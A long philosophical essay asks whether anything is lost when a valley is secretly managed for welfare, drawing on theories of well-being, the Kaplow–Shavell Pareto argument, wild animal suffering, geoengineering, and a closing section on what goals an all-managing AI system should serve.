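*Welfare*, or well-being, is what is ultimately good *for* someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* contrasts it with other kinds of goodness, such as the serenity of a Vermeer, which does the painting itself no good. Philosophers usually distinguish three theories of welfare:

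- **Hedonism.** A life goes well to the extent that pleasure outweighs pain in it.
- **Desire theories.** A life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants.
- **Objective list theories.** Some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people for reasons other than that they enjoy them or want them.

### Enjoyment and the experience machine

Hedonism can explain much of the value of wild places, because people enjoy walking in them and like the thought that nobody arranged the view. If the residents of the managed valley discovered the managers, some would enjoy it less, and a hedonist would count that as a loss. But keeping the managers secret would prevent that loss, and since nobody in the managed valley ever finds out, hedonism implies that the residents have lost nothing.

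Robert Nozick (1974) tests this theory in *The Experience Machine* by imagining a machine that stimulates your brain while you float in a tank. It can give you any experience you like, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, and you won't know that you are in the tank. Nozick asks whether you would plug in for life.

Nozick thought people would refuse, for three reasons. They want to do things, not just feel as if they were doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, and someone floating in a tank is neither brave nor kind. They also don't want to be confined to "a man-made reality", where they can't have contact with anything deeper than what people can construct. If any of these is a good reason, hedonism is false, because a life can lack something important without feeling any different.

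The third reason seems to apply to the managed valley, but the valley is a much milder case. Its residents drink real water and walk among real trees, and they are mistaken only about why the river runs where it does.

Some philosophers doubt that refusing the machine shows much. Weijers, in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, argues that the refusal is best explained by status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, adds risk aversion and tests the explanation by reversing the case. Suppose you learn that your life so far has been a simulation, and someone offers to unplug you. A person who refused the machine only because she values reality should accept, but De Brigard argues that people's answers suggest bias plays a role. Some people who refuse the machine for themselves would advise a stranger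 to use it permanently. Cosker-Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions About the Experience Machine*, replies to De Brigard and Weijers.

Another of Nozick's examples, published in 1989, is less open to this criticism. He describes a man who is happy because he believes that critics admire his art and that his wife and children love him. But the critics snicker behind his back, his wife is unfaithful and his children detest him. Few parents would want such a life for a child, however pleasant it felt. Nobody in the example has to trust a strange machine or give up a familiar life, so status quo bias explains the judgement poorly.

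A hedonist can still accept that people have this intuition but deny that it is true. The Encyclopedia suggests that her best defence starts from the fact that people get more pleasure when they aim at things other than pleasure. A walker who believes that a valley has value of its own may enjoy her walks more than one who is only looking for enjoyment. A hedonist can therefore recommend the belief without accepting it.

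### The wish that wild places exist

According to most desire theories, a wish is fulfilled when the thing wished for happens, whether or not the person hears about it. A resident who wants her river to run free is therefore worse off in the managed valley, even though she never learns about the managers.

Environmental economists use a similar idea, *existence value*, which is the value people place on a thing's existence apart from any use they will make of it. Stabell (2019), in *Existence Value, Preference Satisfaction, and the Ethics of Species Extinction*, examines the version in the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, an influential framework that the United Nations Environment Programme coordinated. The Assessment lists existence value among the cultural benefits people get from ecosystems and bases it on the satisfaction of human preferences.

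The philosopher Derek Parfit raised a problem for any theory that counts every fulfilled wish as a benefit. Suppose you meet a stranger with a disease that seems fatal, and you strongly want him to recover. You never meet again, and years later he recovers without your knowing. It is hard to believe that his recovery makes *your* life better.

Stabell avoids this result with two restrictions. Getting what one wants contributes to welfare only if one is aware of having got it and the preference meets certain standards, such as being well informed and not being sadistic. So if a resident wanted an unmanaged river only because she wrongly thought its water was cleaner, her preference would not count. A resident with a better reason is still worse off in the managed valley, because she cannot be aware that her river is unmanaged when it isn't.

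But the awareness condition excludes some of the cases that existence value is meant to cover. Stabell's example is deep-sea mining, which could wipe out species that scientists barely know. Nobody is aware of an undiscovered species, so its survival can't improve anyone's welfare in this way. Some people may have a general wish that mining cause no extinctions, but it would be odd if the loss of a species mattered only because it disappointed them.

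Another problem is that a person may want the valley left alone for the valley's sake rather than her own. Stabell concludes that such disinterested preferences fit awkwardly into a welfarist framework. He suggests treating them as part of a pluralist ethics of *prima facie duties*, which bind people unless a weightier duty conflicts with them.

Edwards, in *Ethical Preferences and the Assessment of Existence Values*, uses *lexicographic* preferences to examine how such motives affect economists' measurements. These rank options as a dictionary sorts words, using the second letter only when the first letters match. Someone might always choose the option with more wild land, and consider her own comfort only when two options have the same amount. Researchers could still ask what she would pay to protect a valley, but her answer would not measure how much better off the valley made her.

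Desire theories also seem to reverse the order of explanation. Aristotle observed that people desire things because they think them good. The resident wants the river left alone because she thinks a free river is worth having, and she would be surprised to hear that its value lies in satisfying her desire. A desire theory also implies that if everyone stopped wanting free rivers, controlling the last one would be no loss.

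### Contact with something nobody designed

In 1989 Nozick said that a connection with reality is important "whether or not we desire it". This puts the connection on an objective list. If the list includes contact with things that nobody designed, every resident of the managed valley is missing something, even those who have never thought about it.

It may sound arrogant to tell a contented farmer that her life lacks a good she does not want. Some philosophers therefore favour a hybrid theory, in which the things on the list benefit only people who enjoy or want them. On that theory, management harms only the residents who care about wildness.

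Nozick's examples also do not fully support the item that the list needs. The deceived artist and the residents both lack the truth about their lives, but the managers could correct this for the residents by putting up a notice explaining exactly how the valley works. The valley would still be under control, so the value of truth is a reason to manage it honestly, not to stop managing it. To explain why the residents would still be missing something, the list must include contact with *undesigned* reality in particular, which Goodin valued when he said that people need a setting larger than human plans.

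The table shows whether secret management leaves anyone worse off under each theory, if pleasures and everything else on the list stay the same.

| Theory | Residents who want a wild valley | Residents who have never thought about it | A valley that nobody sees or cares about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | No | No | No |
| Desire theory | Yes | No | No |
| Objective list that includes contact with undesigned things | Yes | Yes | No |

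### When welfare really is equal

A welfarist who accepts a desire theory or the longer list can say that the original comparison was unfair. The two valleys were supposed to be equal in welfare, but on her theory the managed valley's residents are slightly worse off. To make the valleys equal, the managers would have to compensate those residents, for example with better harvests.

The comparison is cleaner without people, so suppose both valleys are on islands that nobody will ever discover or think about, and the animals on both do equally well. Every entry in the last column of the table is "No", so a welfarist cannot rank the unmanaged valley higher under any of the three theories. Anyone who still thinks it is better has to reject welfarism. But the intuition that it is better is also least secure in this version, because the managers, unlike Routley's last man, destroy nothing.

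O'Neill (1992), in *The Varieties of Intrinsic Value*, argues that even if all value comes from human attitudes, those attitudes can be about places and times without people. For example, a person alive today can approve of rain forests existing after humans have died out. In O'Neill's view, the objection that nothing can be valuable where nobody values anything confuses the source of value with its object. So someone can believe that people are the source of all value and still reject welfarism.

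The Encyclopedia leaves room for the idea that a plant's life can be good for the plant, but counting the welfare of plants would not distinguish the two valleys, because their trees are equally healthy. The welfarist would have to say that the valley as a whole has a welfare, and that steering lowers it even when every living thing in the valley thrives. She would then be a welfarist in name only, because "the valley's welfare" would just be another term for its independence.

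She has two better replies. One is that the example introduces a difference it was meant to exclude. Readers are told that nobody will ever know about the managers, but they themselves know, and may be reacting to their own dismay.

A second possible explanation is that the intuition reflects the usual risks of management. People have learned to be wary of real managers, and that wariness may not disappear just because a philosopher stipulates that nothing will go wrong. A welfarist can approve of this wariness as a habit that usually protects people.

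De Brigard's reversal suggests a way to test both replies. Suppose you learn that hidden keepers have always managed a valley you love, and that they could stop tomorrow without harming anyone. If you would rather they stopped, an attachment to the familiar can't explain your preference. If you would leave the keepers in place, but would also oppose introducing keepers into an unmanaged valley, you may mainly dislike change. A defender of wildness could instead explain those two answers by arguing that bringing a free valley under control destroys more than ending control could restore. She would need to show that this argument isn't just status quo bias restated.

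These replies make the intuition weaker evidence against welfarism. They don't show that the intuition is wrong, because a judgement can be true even if people might have formed it out of caution. The welfarist therefore also needs a positive argument.

### Everyone better off, but a lower score

The best-known such argument comes from two Harvard scholars, Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell. It uses the *Pareto principle*, which holds that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, it is the better outcome. Kaplow and Shavell (2001), in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, argue that any method that gives weight to something besides welfare will sometimes break this rule. The proof is short:

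1. If a method doesn't depend only on welfare, there must be two outcomes that are equally good for every person but that the method scores differently. The two valleys are an example.
2. Take some good that everyone wants more of, such as money, and give each person in the lower-scoring outcome a little extra.
3. If the gift is small enough, that outcome still has the lower score.
4. Everyone now prefers the outcome that the method ranks lower.

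The third step relies on a *continuity condition*, under which a very small change in the amount of this good makes only a very small difference to the score. Without it, a single penny might be enough to close the gap.

Suppose a method adds up everyone's welfare and gives 10 extra points to a valley that nobody manages. If a hundred people each have a welfare of 50, the unmanaged valley scores:

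(100 × 50) + 10 = 5,010

In the managed valley each person has a welfare of 50.05, so it scores:

100 × 50.05 = 5,005

The unmanaged valley scores 5 points higher under this method, although all hundred people would be better off in the managed one. Their extra welfare could come from something other than the management, such as each resident finding a coin.

With 10 points for naturalness and a hundred people, the method rejects any equal gain of less than 0.1 per person. At exactly 0.1 the valleys tie, and above that the managed valley ranks higher. Giving naturalness less weight makes the conflict smaller but doesn't remove it. If naturalness were worth only one point, the method would still reject a gain of 0.005 per person.

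Marc Fleurbaey, Bertil Tungodden and Howard Chang objected that many theorists define welfarism more strictly. Under the stricter definition, each society must judge outcomes by welfare alone, and all societies must combine people's welfare in the same way. Proving the second requirement takes further assumptions. In their reply, Kaplow and Shavell (2004) agreed but thought the point irrelevant, because the principles they were attacking already violate the first requirement. Valuing naturalness violates it too, because a single society would then choose between two valleys on grounds other than welfare. The objection therefore does not protect that value from Kaplow and Shavell's argument.

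### Accepting the result

A *pluralist*, who thinks that outcomes can be better or worse in ways that have nothing to do with welfare, can accept Kaplow and Shavell's conclusion. If naturalness matters in itself, it should sometimes justify a loss of welfare, and it would be strange if it could justify a loss to some people but never a smaller loss shared by all. In the example, each person gives up a thousandth of her welfare to keep a valley wild.

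The losses in welfare can add up, however. Suppose the same hundred people face this choice about a thousand valleys, and managing each one would raise everyone's welfare by 0.05. If they manage all the valleys, each person will have a welfare of 100, and the total score will be 10,000. If they manage none, each person will stay at 50, but the valleys will add 10 points each, for a total of 15,000. By this method, they should therefore leave every valley unmanaged, even though each person would have only half the welfare they could have had.

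The pluralist can avoid this by saying that each further wild valley adds less value than the one before, which fits Hettinger's point about rarity. If all the wild valleys together could never add more than 100 points, naturalness could never justify making a hundred people lose more than 1 point of welfare each. But she then has to defend the limit, and the idea of naturalness doesn't determine where it should be. She must also accept that all hundred people are worse off for the sake of something that isn't good for any of them.

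### Using naturalness only to break ties

Chang (2000), in *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian*, argues that Kaplow and Shavell claim too much. Their proof assumes the continuity condition, and Chang points out that a method without it can rank outcomes by welfare and use some other principle to break ties. Such a method never violates the Pareto principle. Chang had fairness in mind, but naturalness would work the same way. The unmanaged valley would rank higher if everyone in both valleys had a welfare of 50, but the managed valley would rank higher if its residents had even slightly more.

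A value that only breaks ties is also very weak, because exact ties almost never happen. If one person in the managed valley enjoyed one extra biscuit, total welfare there would be higher and the other valley's wildness would count for nothing. The pluralist might treat nearly equal totals as ties, but 5,005 is nearly equal to 5,000, so the pluralist would again reject an outcome that was better for everyone because it was less natural.

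Putting naturalness first, as a person with Edwards's lexicographic preferences might, also violates the continuity condition, but it makes the conflict with Pareto far worse, because the unmanaged valley would rank higher even if management could raise everyone's welfare from 50 to 1,000.

### A limit on what people may do

Another pluralist says that non-interference is a limit on action, like the rule against reading other people's letters, and should not be part of the score. A postman who opens letters does wrong even if nobody finds out and everyone's post arrives sooner. Similarly, people might have a duty not to take control of a wild valley, even if doing so would raise the score.

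The result still applies to this view, because a society that obeys the limit stays at 50 when everyone could have had 50.05. Kaplow and Shavell also direct their argument against such principles, including Kant's.

Chang proposes letting people waive limits that protect their rights. His method starts from the fairest available option, which people have a right to insist on. Another option can outrank it only if everyone would agree to the change. Kaplow and Shavell object that under such a method the tiniest saving in administrative costs can outweigh any amount of unfairness. Chang replies that this happens only when everyone prefers the cheaper option, and that in other cases fairness still carries full weight.

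If people had a right to an unmanaged valley, they could waive it in the same way. Kaplow and Shavell also assume that the ranking of two options doesn't depend on whether a third is available, and a waivable right breaks this assumption. Imagine a valley with two residents and three options:

| Option | Ann's welfare | Ben's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the valley alone | 50 | 50 |
| Gentle management | 51 | 51 |
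| Heavy management | 80 | 49 |

Both residents would waive their right in favour of gentle management. Ben would refuse heavy management, so it ranks below leaving the valley alone, and therefore below gentle management. But suppose a landslide has destroyed the unmanaged valley. Ben can no longer insist on leaving it alone, and if the method then adds up welfare, heavy management beats gentle management by 129 to 102. Chang reports that Kaplow and Shavell call such reversals absurd. Chang thinks the reversals make sense if people have rights, since what someone will agree to depends on what she could otherwise claim. Ben's case seems to support Chang.

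A right that people can waive still protects people, not the valley. If all hundred residents would gain 0.05 from management, they can waive the right, and the valley has no further protection. The defender could say the valley itself holds the right, but a valley can't waive anything, so the limit would again leave everyone worse off.

It is also unclear what would create such a right. O'Neill argues that natural things have value in the strongest sense, independently of what anyone thinks of them, but that this value does not by itself create any obligation. Someone who defends nature must still show that its value contributes to human well-being. If restraint towards wild places is part of a good human life, a welfarist can count it. The residents would then lose something when they took control of the valley, and their welfare might not rise to 50.05.

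A limit on action also fails to identify any loss, though it might be enough to protect the valley. Welfarism is a view about what makes outcomes better or worse, so a person can accept it and still believe that some ways of producing good outcomes are wrong. She could say that managers must leave the valley alone and also that the world would be no worse if they didn't.

### Does unanimity settle what is better?

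The boldest reply is that an outcome can be better for everyone without being better overall. The Pareto principle seems obvious partly because it combines two ideas, that everyone *prefers* an outcome and that everyone is *better off* in it. But people can prefer an outcome in which they are worse off. Suppose the hundred residents know that management would make each of them 0.05 better off, and all of them would still rather leave the river alone. If the principle is about preferences, it favours the unmanaged valley, but if it is about welfare, it favours management even though no resident prefers it.

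As Chang notes, Kaplow and Shavell use "well-being" and "utility" as synonyms. They could say that the residents' wish for a free river is part of their welfare, so the managed valley was never worth 50.05 to them. But this assumes that fulfilling any wish is good for the person who has it, and Parfit's stranger gives us reason to doubt that. If some wishes are disinterested, welfare and preference can differ, and a principle based only on welfare loses much of its appeal.

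This helps the pluralist only when the residents care about the river. In the harder case, all hundred people understand the choice and want the management, and she has to say that they are all choosing the worse outcome. Her position is coherent, since a whole town can prefer a bad statue to a good one without making it any better. But the statue's critics can point to clumsily carved hands or a dull face. The managed valley looks exactly like the unmanaged one, so the pluralist can point only to its history and its managers.

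A pluralist can reduce this difficulty by separating what is better from who should decide. Kaplow and Shavell's result is about methods of assessing policy. She may think that the world loses something when the valley comes under control, and also that the hundred residents are entitled to accept the loss if they all agree. She can try to persuade them, but she does not claim the authority to overrule them.

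Naturalness could still affect the decision when people disagree. If management benefits ninety-nine residents and harms one, the Pareto principle doesn't rank the two outcomes. Most real decisions about rivers and forests involve such conflicts, since a dam that supplies water to one farm usually floods another. In these cases the pluralist can give naturalness some weight without opposing a unanimous preference, though she still has to say how much.

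## Does wild animal suffering favour management?

The animals in the two valleys were equally well off only by assumption. Managers who could turn a herd without leaving a trace could presumably also cure its diseases and feed it through a hard winter. The managed valley would then be a better place for an animal to live, and anyone who wanted to leave the other valley alone would have to justify the suffering there.

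### Mill's indictment

Mill supports his charge that nature is cruel with a long list of examples. He says nearly every act for which courts hang or imprison people is among "nature's every-day performances". Everyone dies, many after long torture. Wild beasts devour people, stones crush them, and others burn, starve or freeze. One hurricane can ruin a season's hopes, and a small chemical change in an edible root can starve a million people, presumably a reference to the Irish potato famine.

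Mill divides nonhuman animals, almost without exception, into "devourers and devoured", and points out that many seem unable to live on anything but other animals. He says that if people took this as a creator's instructions, it would more than justify the worst crimes.

Mill expects the reply that natural evils serve some wise purpose. He thinks nobody consistently believes this, because anyone who did would have to consider it impious to drain a marsh, cure a toothache or put up an umbrella. He also distrusts awe at nature, because he thinks oceans and precipices impress people by their vastness, and that the feeling is closer to terror than to admiration of anything good. This is a fair warning to anyone who, like Goodin, values nature for being larger than human plans.

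Mill concludes that people should keep trying to amend the course of nature and bring the part they can control closer to justice and goodness. But most of his examples are of harm to humans. He uses animal suffering mainly as evidence against an all-powerful and benevolent creator, and he does not propose that people protect wild animals from predators.

### From one tortoise to whole ecosystems

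*The emerging movement against wild animal suffering and its potential implications* (Sandler and Palmer, 2025) describes a growing group of animal ethicists and welfare researchers who want ecosystem managers to aim for the welfare of individual animals. "Compassionate" conservationists already ask people not to kill or hurt animals in the course of conservation. The newer movement also wants to reduce suffering that people had no part in causing.

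One argument for it starts on a remote footpath:

1. A hiker who finds an injured stranger should help, even though she did not cause the injury.
2. A tortoise that has tipped onto its back is also suffering, will die without help, and costs less to rescue.
3. The fact that the tortoise isn't human is not a good enough reason to ignore its suffering.
4. So the hiker should help the tortoise, and people should help other wild animals when they can.

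Someone can accept this and still think the stranger should come first. The argument supports managing a whole ecosystem, such as a valley, only if it contains a great deal of suffering and managers can reduce that suffering without causing more elsewhere.

The claim that wild animals suffer a great deal rests on how they reproduce. Biologists call species that have many young and invest little in each *r-strategists*, and species that have few young and look after them, such as elephants, *K-strategists*. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued in 1995 that evolution would probably produce more suffering than enjoyment, since in many species most of the young fail to survive and breed. The philosopher Oscar Horta made a similar case in 2010 with examples such as the Atlantic cod, which can lay millions of eggs. In his thesis on wild animal suffering and conservation, Tristan Katz (2025) accepts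 estimates that most sentient beings alive today are wild animals and that most of these animals will die before adulthood.

In 2019, Ng and Zach Groff found an error in the model behind Ng's mathematical argument, and the corrected version does not settle whether suffering or enjoyment is greater. The argument from early death does not depend on that model, but it also has a gap.

### The arithmetic of a frog pond

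Suppose that a female frog lays 1,500 eggs in each of two springs, 3,000 in all, and that the number of frogs in the pond is stable. On average, two of her young must then survive to breed, one to replace her and one to replace a male. The other 2,998, or 99.9%, die before breeding.

To get from deaths to welfare, give a good adult life a value of 100. The total for her young is then:

total = (2 × 100) + (number of the others that ever feel anything × average value of their short lives)

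If all 2,998 could feel, the total would be negative as soon as the average short life was worse than about −0.07. So an early death would need to be only about a fifteen-hundredth as bad as a good adult life is good. This is why the argument seems so powerful. But the result depends heavily on two numbers that nobody knows:

| Assumption | Young that die early but can feel | Average value of their lives | Total |
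|---|---|---|---|
| Few ever feel anything | 300 | −0.1 | +170 |
| Half can feel, and their lives are slightly bad | 1,500 | −0.2 | −100 |
| Half can feel, and their lives are slightly good | 1,500 | +0.1 | +350 |

The step from 3,000 eggs to 2,998 early deaths is sound. The doubtful step is the next one, from early deaths to bad lives.

Part of the uncertainty is about sentience, the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. Sandler and Palmer report general agreement that all mammals and birds are sentient, and strong evidence that reptiles, amphibians, bony fish and cephalopods such as octopuses are too. Claims that some insects are sentient are contested. Strong evidence that adult frogs are sentient doesn't show when tadpoles become so, and an egg that a fungus kills on its second day almost certainly never feels anything.

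The quality of a short life is just as uncertain. A tadpole might graze contentedly for three weeks before a newt kills it in a few seconds, or it might be hungry the whole time. Clare Palmer has objected that defenders of the claim that most wild animals have very bad lives haven't given strong enough evidence for it. The high death rate is a reason to investigate the claim, but can't establish it.

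The answer also depends on how welfare is defined. Conservationists have traditionally linked an animal's welfare to its ability to behave naturally. Sandler and Palmer describe a shift towards defining welfare by how life feels to the animal, partly because some natural behaviour, such as fighting between males, causes injury or death. Protecting a habitat tends to improve welfare almost by definition on the older view, but on the newer one it may simply allow more animals to be born into bad lives.

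### What the managers would do

People now propose fairly modest interventions, such as vaccination, fertility control and help for animals after extreme weather. The long-term ambitions are much larger. In 2007 the philosopher Martha Nussbaum wrote of "the gradual supplanting of the natural by the just". Others have suggested engineering predators so that they no longer hunt.

In *Wild Animal Ethics* (2020), the philosopher Kyle Johannsen defends one of the fullest programmes for reducing wild animal suffering. He thinks people have a collective duty to help wild animals. According to Mullineaux's (2023) review, Johannsen argues against destroying ecosystems to prevent suffering, because he thinks the duty not to harm animals is generally stronger than the duty to help them. He prefers to use gene editing to change how animals eat and reproduce.

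The frog pond shows why he gives so much attention to reproduction. If each female lays 3,000 eggs and the population is stable, 2,998 of her young will die before breeding, whatever the managers do. If they removed the newts, more tadpoles would starve instead. But if each female laid ten eggs and the population stayed stable, only eight of her young would die before breeding.

Johannsen also considers *gene drives*, genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population by themselves. One advantage he sees is that they might reduce suffering without continuous management. The frogs would be much less natural, because people would have designed how they breed. But if nobody corrected the pond afterwards, it could be almost as wild as before, like one of Vogel's wild artefacts. The argument from suffering therefore threatens naturalness more directly than it threatens wildness.

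### Rolston's defence of predation

Holmes Rolston defends natural processes while accepting that predation causes pain. He argues that predators have shaped the sharp sight and speed of deer, and that fast deer have in turn shaped their predators. One animal's death also feeds another. On this view, people can't admire deer and also wish there had been no predation, because deer as we know them wouldn't exist without millions of years of it.

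Rolston applied this attitude to an outbreak of pinkeye among the bighorn sheep of Yellowstone National Park in the winter of 1981–82. Half-blind animals fell from cliffs or starved, and more than half the herd died. The park's managers chose not to treat the disease because it was natural, and Rolston defended them.

His argument explains what predation has achieved, but a deer killed by a wolf gains nothing from the keener sight of deer a thousand generations later. The argument also works better against ending all predation than against treating a single animal. Evolution would have continued if a vet had cured the sheep, so defending the park's decision requires the further premise that even small interferences take away something important.

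A manager who knew every consequence of her actions could keep deer fast without wolves by choosing which ones breed, and could produce new species as varied as any that evolution would have made. If predation matters only because of what it produces, she would have no reason to keep it. The only part of Rolston's view that would still apply to her is the belief that an undirected process has value of its own. The same belief led some people to prefer the first valley, and the achievements of predation add little support for it.

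A defender of the first valley might answer the smallpox objection by saying that freedom from design adds value only to things that are good for other reasons. But if most animal lives in the valley are bad, the animals' welfare can't be one of those reasons. She could still point to the valley's beauty and variety, though she would have to explain why these are enough to make it good.

### Do wild animals have a claim to be left alone?

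Another reply is based on the animals' freedom. Most people would refuse to let a wise stranger run their lives, even if it meant living longer and suffering less. Wild animals also make choices, such as where to den and whom to follow. In *Zoopolis* (2011), Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka argue that wild animals form something like sovereign communities, which outsiders may help in some ways but should not rule.

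*How Should We Help Wild Animals Cope with Climate Change?*, a study of the endangered Iberian lynx, compares two views that disagree about whether people may harm some animals to help others, for instance by breeding them in captivity. On the animal rights view associated with Tom Regan, some actions, such as taking away an animal's freedom, are unacceptable in principle. A utilitarian, who judges actions by their results for everyone's welfare, may allow them if the outcome is best overall.

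This reply holds up better than Rolston's if we assume the manager has perfect knowledge. A doctor who knows exactly what is good for a patient still has no right to lock her up to make sure she gets it, and a wildlife manager might have no right to do the same to a lynx.

But a right to be left alone protects less than it first seems to. A vaccine hidden in bait takes away no freedom that a fox would miss. A tadpole that dies in its third week has had very little liberty to protect. Gene editing before conception restricts no existing animal. It affects which animals come into existence, and an animal can't have a right to be left alone before it exists. There may be other objections to gene editing. Bossert and Potthast (2024), in *Genetic Engineering, Nature Conservation, and Animal Ethics*, argue that there is no moral need to genetically engineer wild animals for their welfare.

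The liberty reply also gives a different reason for restraint from Elliot's or Preston's. It is a reason to leave *animals* alone, so it would not count against managing a valley with only plants and rivers. And if freedom is simply part of what makes an animal's life go well, a welfarist can include it in total welfare.

### What if nobody knows what would happen?

Most people's first reply is that managers would make things worse. Curing a disease among deer might let the herd grow until it strips the hillside of plants, and then more deer would starve than the disease would have killed. Leopold saw something similar after hunters shot the wolves. Even a successful intervention in one species affects what it eats and what eats it, and no one can yet compare the welfare of a thousand tadpoles with that of a newt.

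For now, this is a very strong argument against large interventions. It is weaker against small ones whose effects people can check, such as turning over the tortoise. Johannsen acknowledges the danger but takes it as a reason to look for safer methods.

The argument from human ignorance does not apply to a manager who knows the consequences of intervening. She might discover that most wild lives are good and that no change would improve them. She should then do nothing, but her reason would be the animals' welfare, not the value of leaving them alone. Someone who relies only on this argument has not shown that unmanaged nature has any value of its own.

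### Animals under an engineered climate

Solar geoengineering would affect wild animals everywhere, but the ethical debate has been almost entirely about people. Svoboda was an early exception. He argued in *The Ethics of Geoengineering* that aerosols threaten substantial harm to humans and other animals. He concluded that they are ethically problematic, at least at first sight, whether we give moral weight only to humans, to other animals as well, or to all living things.

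In *Geoengineering and Animal Ethics*, Bossert and Palmer (2026) ask whether stratospheric aerosol injection is wrong in principle from the standpoint of animal ethics and, if it isn't, what ethicists would need to consider. On the second question, they point to gaps in research on how aerosols would affect animals, what this would do to their welfare, and what justice would require if theories of justice included animals.

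The two questions need different kinds of answer. A rights theorist might think it wrong to impose a planetary risk on animals for human benefit, whatever the results. A utilitarian has no such objection in principle and needs to know the results. Bossert (2025) says that one thing still missing is a comparison of animal well-being in climates with and without geoengineering.

Studies of biodiversity can't fill this gap. *Potentially dangerous consequences for biodiversity of solar geoengineering implementation and termination* examines how fast species would have to move to keep up with a changing climate if solar geoengineering started quickly or stopped suddenly, but a species can keep up while most of its members live badly.

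The high rate of early death among wild animals could even reverse an earlier argument for aerosols. Svoboda and Haqq-Misra counted the extra plant growth they expected under aerosols as a sign of flourishing. But more plants would probably feed more animals, which would count against the engineered world if the average wild animal's life is bad. A welfarist who includes animals can't tell whether the extra growth is a benefit without knowing whether that average life is good or bad.

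### How much suffering is non-interference worth?

A welfarist who includes animals in her concern gives wildness no value apart from its effects on welfare. If the lives in an unmanaged valley are bad on balance, she will want this corrected as soon as someone can do so safely. Even if they are good on balance, she should favour any management that would make them better. Her uncertainty is about facts, and enough research could in principle remove it.

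A pluralist thinks the suffering and the loss of independence are both bad, and research alone can't settle how she should weigh them. Suppose, as before, that she gives 10 points to a wild valley in which each resident has a welfare of 50, and that a good frog life is worth a five-thousandth of a resident's, or 0.01. In the middle row of the frog table, the total welfare of each female's young is then −0.01. If management could raise that total to zero, a valley with a thousand breeding females would gain 10 points in every generation. That would cancel the value of the valley's wildness, even without counting the mice or the fish.

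If she raised the value of wildness to 1,000 points, her method would favour keeping the valley unmanaged even if a hundred human residents each lost as much as 10 points, a fifth of their welfare. If she thinks that is too much for people to lose, she needs a reason to let frogs lose as much or more. The example already reflects the view that animal suffering matters less than human suffering, since it counts a frog's life at a tiny fraction of a person's.

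She could instead treat non-interference as a limit on action. Sebo (2021) suggests that humans reduce the wild animal suffering they cause, as long as they can do so respectfully and effectively, and he thinks people with different moral theories should accept this as a practical compromise. It suits someone who values independence, because much of the work would be withdrawing human influence. But it doesn't address natural suffering, and a drought hurts a frog just as much if people had no part in it. Anyone who agrees with Preston that people could take control of the climate to stop a deadly natural warming has already accepted that natural suffering can override the limit, and needs to explain why animal suffering never could.

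Some conflicts between reducing animal suffering and preserving wildness are milder than others. The New World screwworm, one of Sandler and Palmer's examples, is a fly whose larvae eat the flesh of living animals. Governments drove it out of North and Central America by releasing sterilised males, which mate without producing young. Someone who cares about wildness could accept the loss of one parasite from herds that otherwise run free, particularly if the releases then stopped. But workers had to keep releasing sterile flies in Panama to prevent the screwworm from returning from South America, and since 2023 it has spread north again.

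## What could be missing if an AI system set outcomes well?

Some writers on AI imagine a system that could manage almost everything, including rivers, farms, hospitals and laws, whereas a ranger manages one valley and climate operators would manage a few global averages. No system has that role today. Even in conservation, the 2026 version of CAPTAIN that Quintero Ossa and colleagues tested only chose which areas to protect, and did so in a simulation.

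Suppose engineers build such a system, and it serves the welfare of people and animals, hardly ever makes mistakes, and resists misuse. These assumptions set aside most of what people fear about powerful AI, just as the example of the two valleys set aside careless managers. If something is still missing, either the system's goal leaves it out or the problem is having a system set outcomes at all.

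### Serving people's interests

AI *alignment* is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals they should. The philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, compares six things a system could do for a person:

1. Follow her instructions.
2. Do what she intends.
3. Satisfy the preferences that her behaviour reveals.
4. Satisfy the preferences she would have if she were rational and informed.
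5. Serve her interests, meaning what is objectively best for her.
6. Do what it morally ought to do, as she or her society defines that.

Gabriel sees much to recommend in the fifth goal. A system that served people's interests would not help them harm themselves, and most people agree about the main parts of a good life, such as health and friendship. But he warns that this goal may overlook other things that matter morally, such as the intrinsic value of the environment. The imagined system has this gap because it serves only welfare. A welfarist will reply that the system overlooks nothing of value, since only welfare is valuable in itself.

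A system with the sixth goal could give weight to the natural world for its own sake. But in practice, engineers could align it only with somebody's beliefs about value, and people disagree about how much a wild valley matters. Gabriel therefore thinks the main task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair.

The way engineers build a system may also favour some values over others. Reinforcement learning maximises a numerical reward, which suits moral theories that tell people to maximise something good. Gabriel suggests it may be harder to make such a system reliably respect rights. Engineers could easily reward a system for each valley left unmanaged, but they might struggle to enforce a rule against taking control of valleys.

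Seth Baum and Andrea Owe, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, think AI ethics has neglected everything except people. Owe and Baum (2021), in *Moral consideration of nonhumans in the ethics of artificial intelligence*, found that only 8 of 84 sets of AI ethics principles addressed nonhumans. Baum and Owe (2023), in *From AI for People to AI for the World and the Universe*, add that only 10 of 82 publications on AI and sustainability treated nonhumans as mattering for their own sake. They also point out that a system that learns values from human behaviour may not learn what matters for other species.

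Including nonhumans in an AI system's goals would not be enough to protect their independence. Baum and Owe put forward a principle that AI must above all "enhance the wellbeing and flourishing of all sentient life and the natural environment". A system could follow this principle by watering every forest in every drought, or by designing new species if its designers measured flourishing by the number of species. Baum and Owe (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Needs Environmental Ethics*, note that such "artificial biodiversity" would come from processes other than evolution, and want ethicists to work out whether that matters.

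### What remains when ignorance ends

In *On green*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) tries to describe an outlook that favours letting things be over controlling them. He uses the five colours of the card game Magic: The Gathering to stand for kinds of motive. White stands for morality, blue for knowledge, black for power and red for passion. Green is harder to define, but he associates it with nature, tradition and a willingness to receive what the world offers. His model is Ogion, a wizard in Ursula Le Guin's novel *A Wizard of Earthsea*, who once stopped an earthquake but lets the rain fall when other wizards would use magic to keep it off.

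People who don't share the green outlook tend to interpret it through motives they already accept. In terms of knowledge, they read it as a warning against remaking things one does not understand; in terms of morality, as a rule against violating others' rights; and in terms of power, as advice to save one's strength when nothing can be done. All three reasons are much weaker here, because the imagined system understands the world, harms nobody and can do almost anything.

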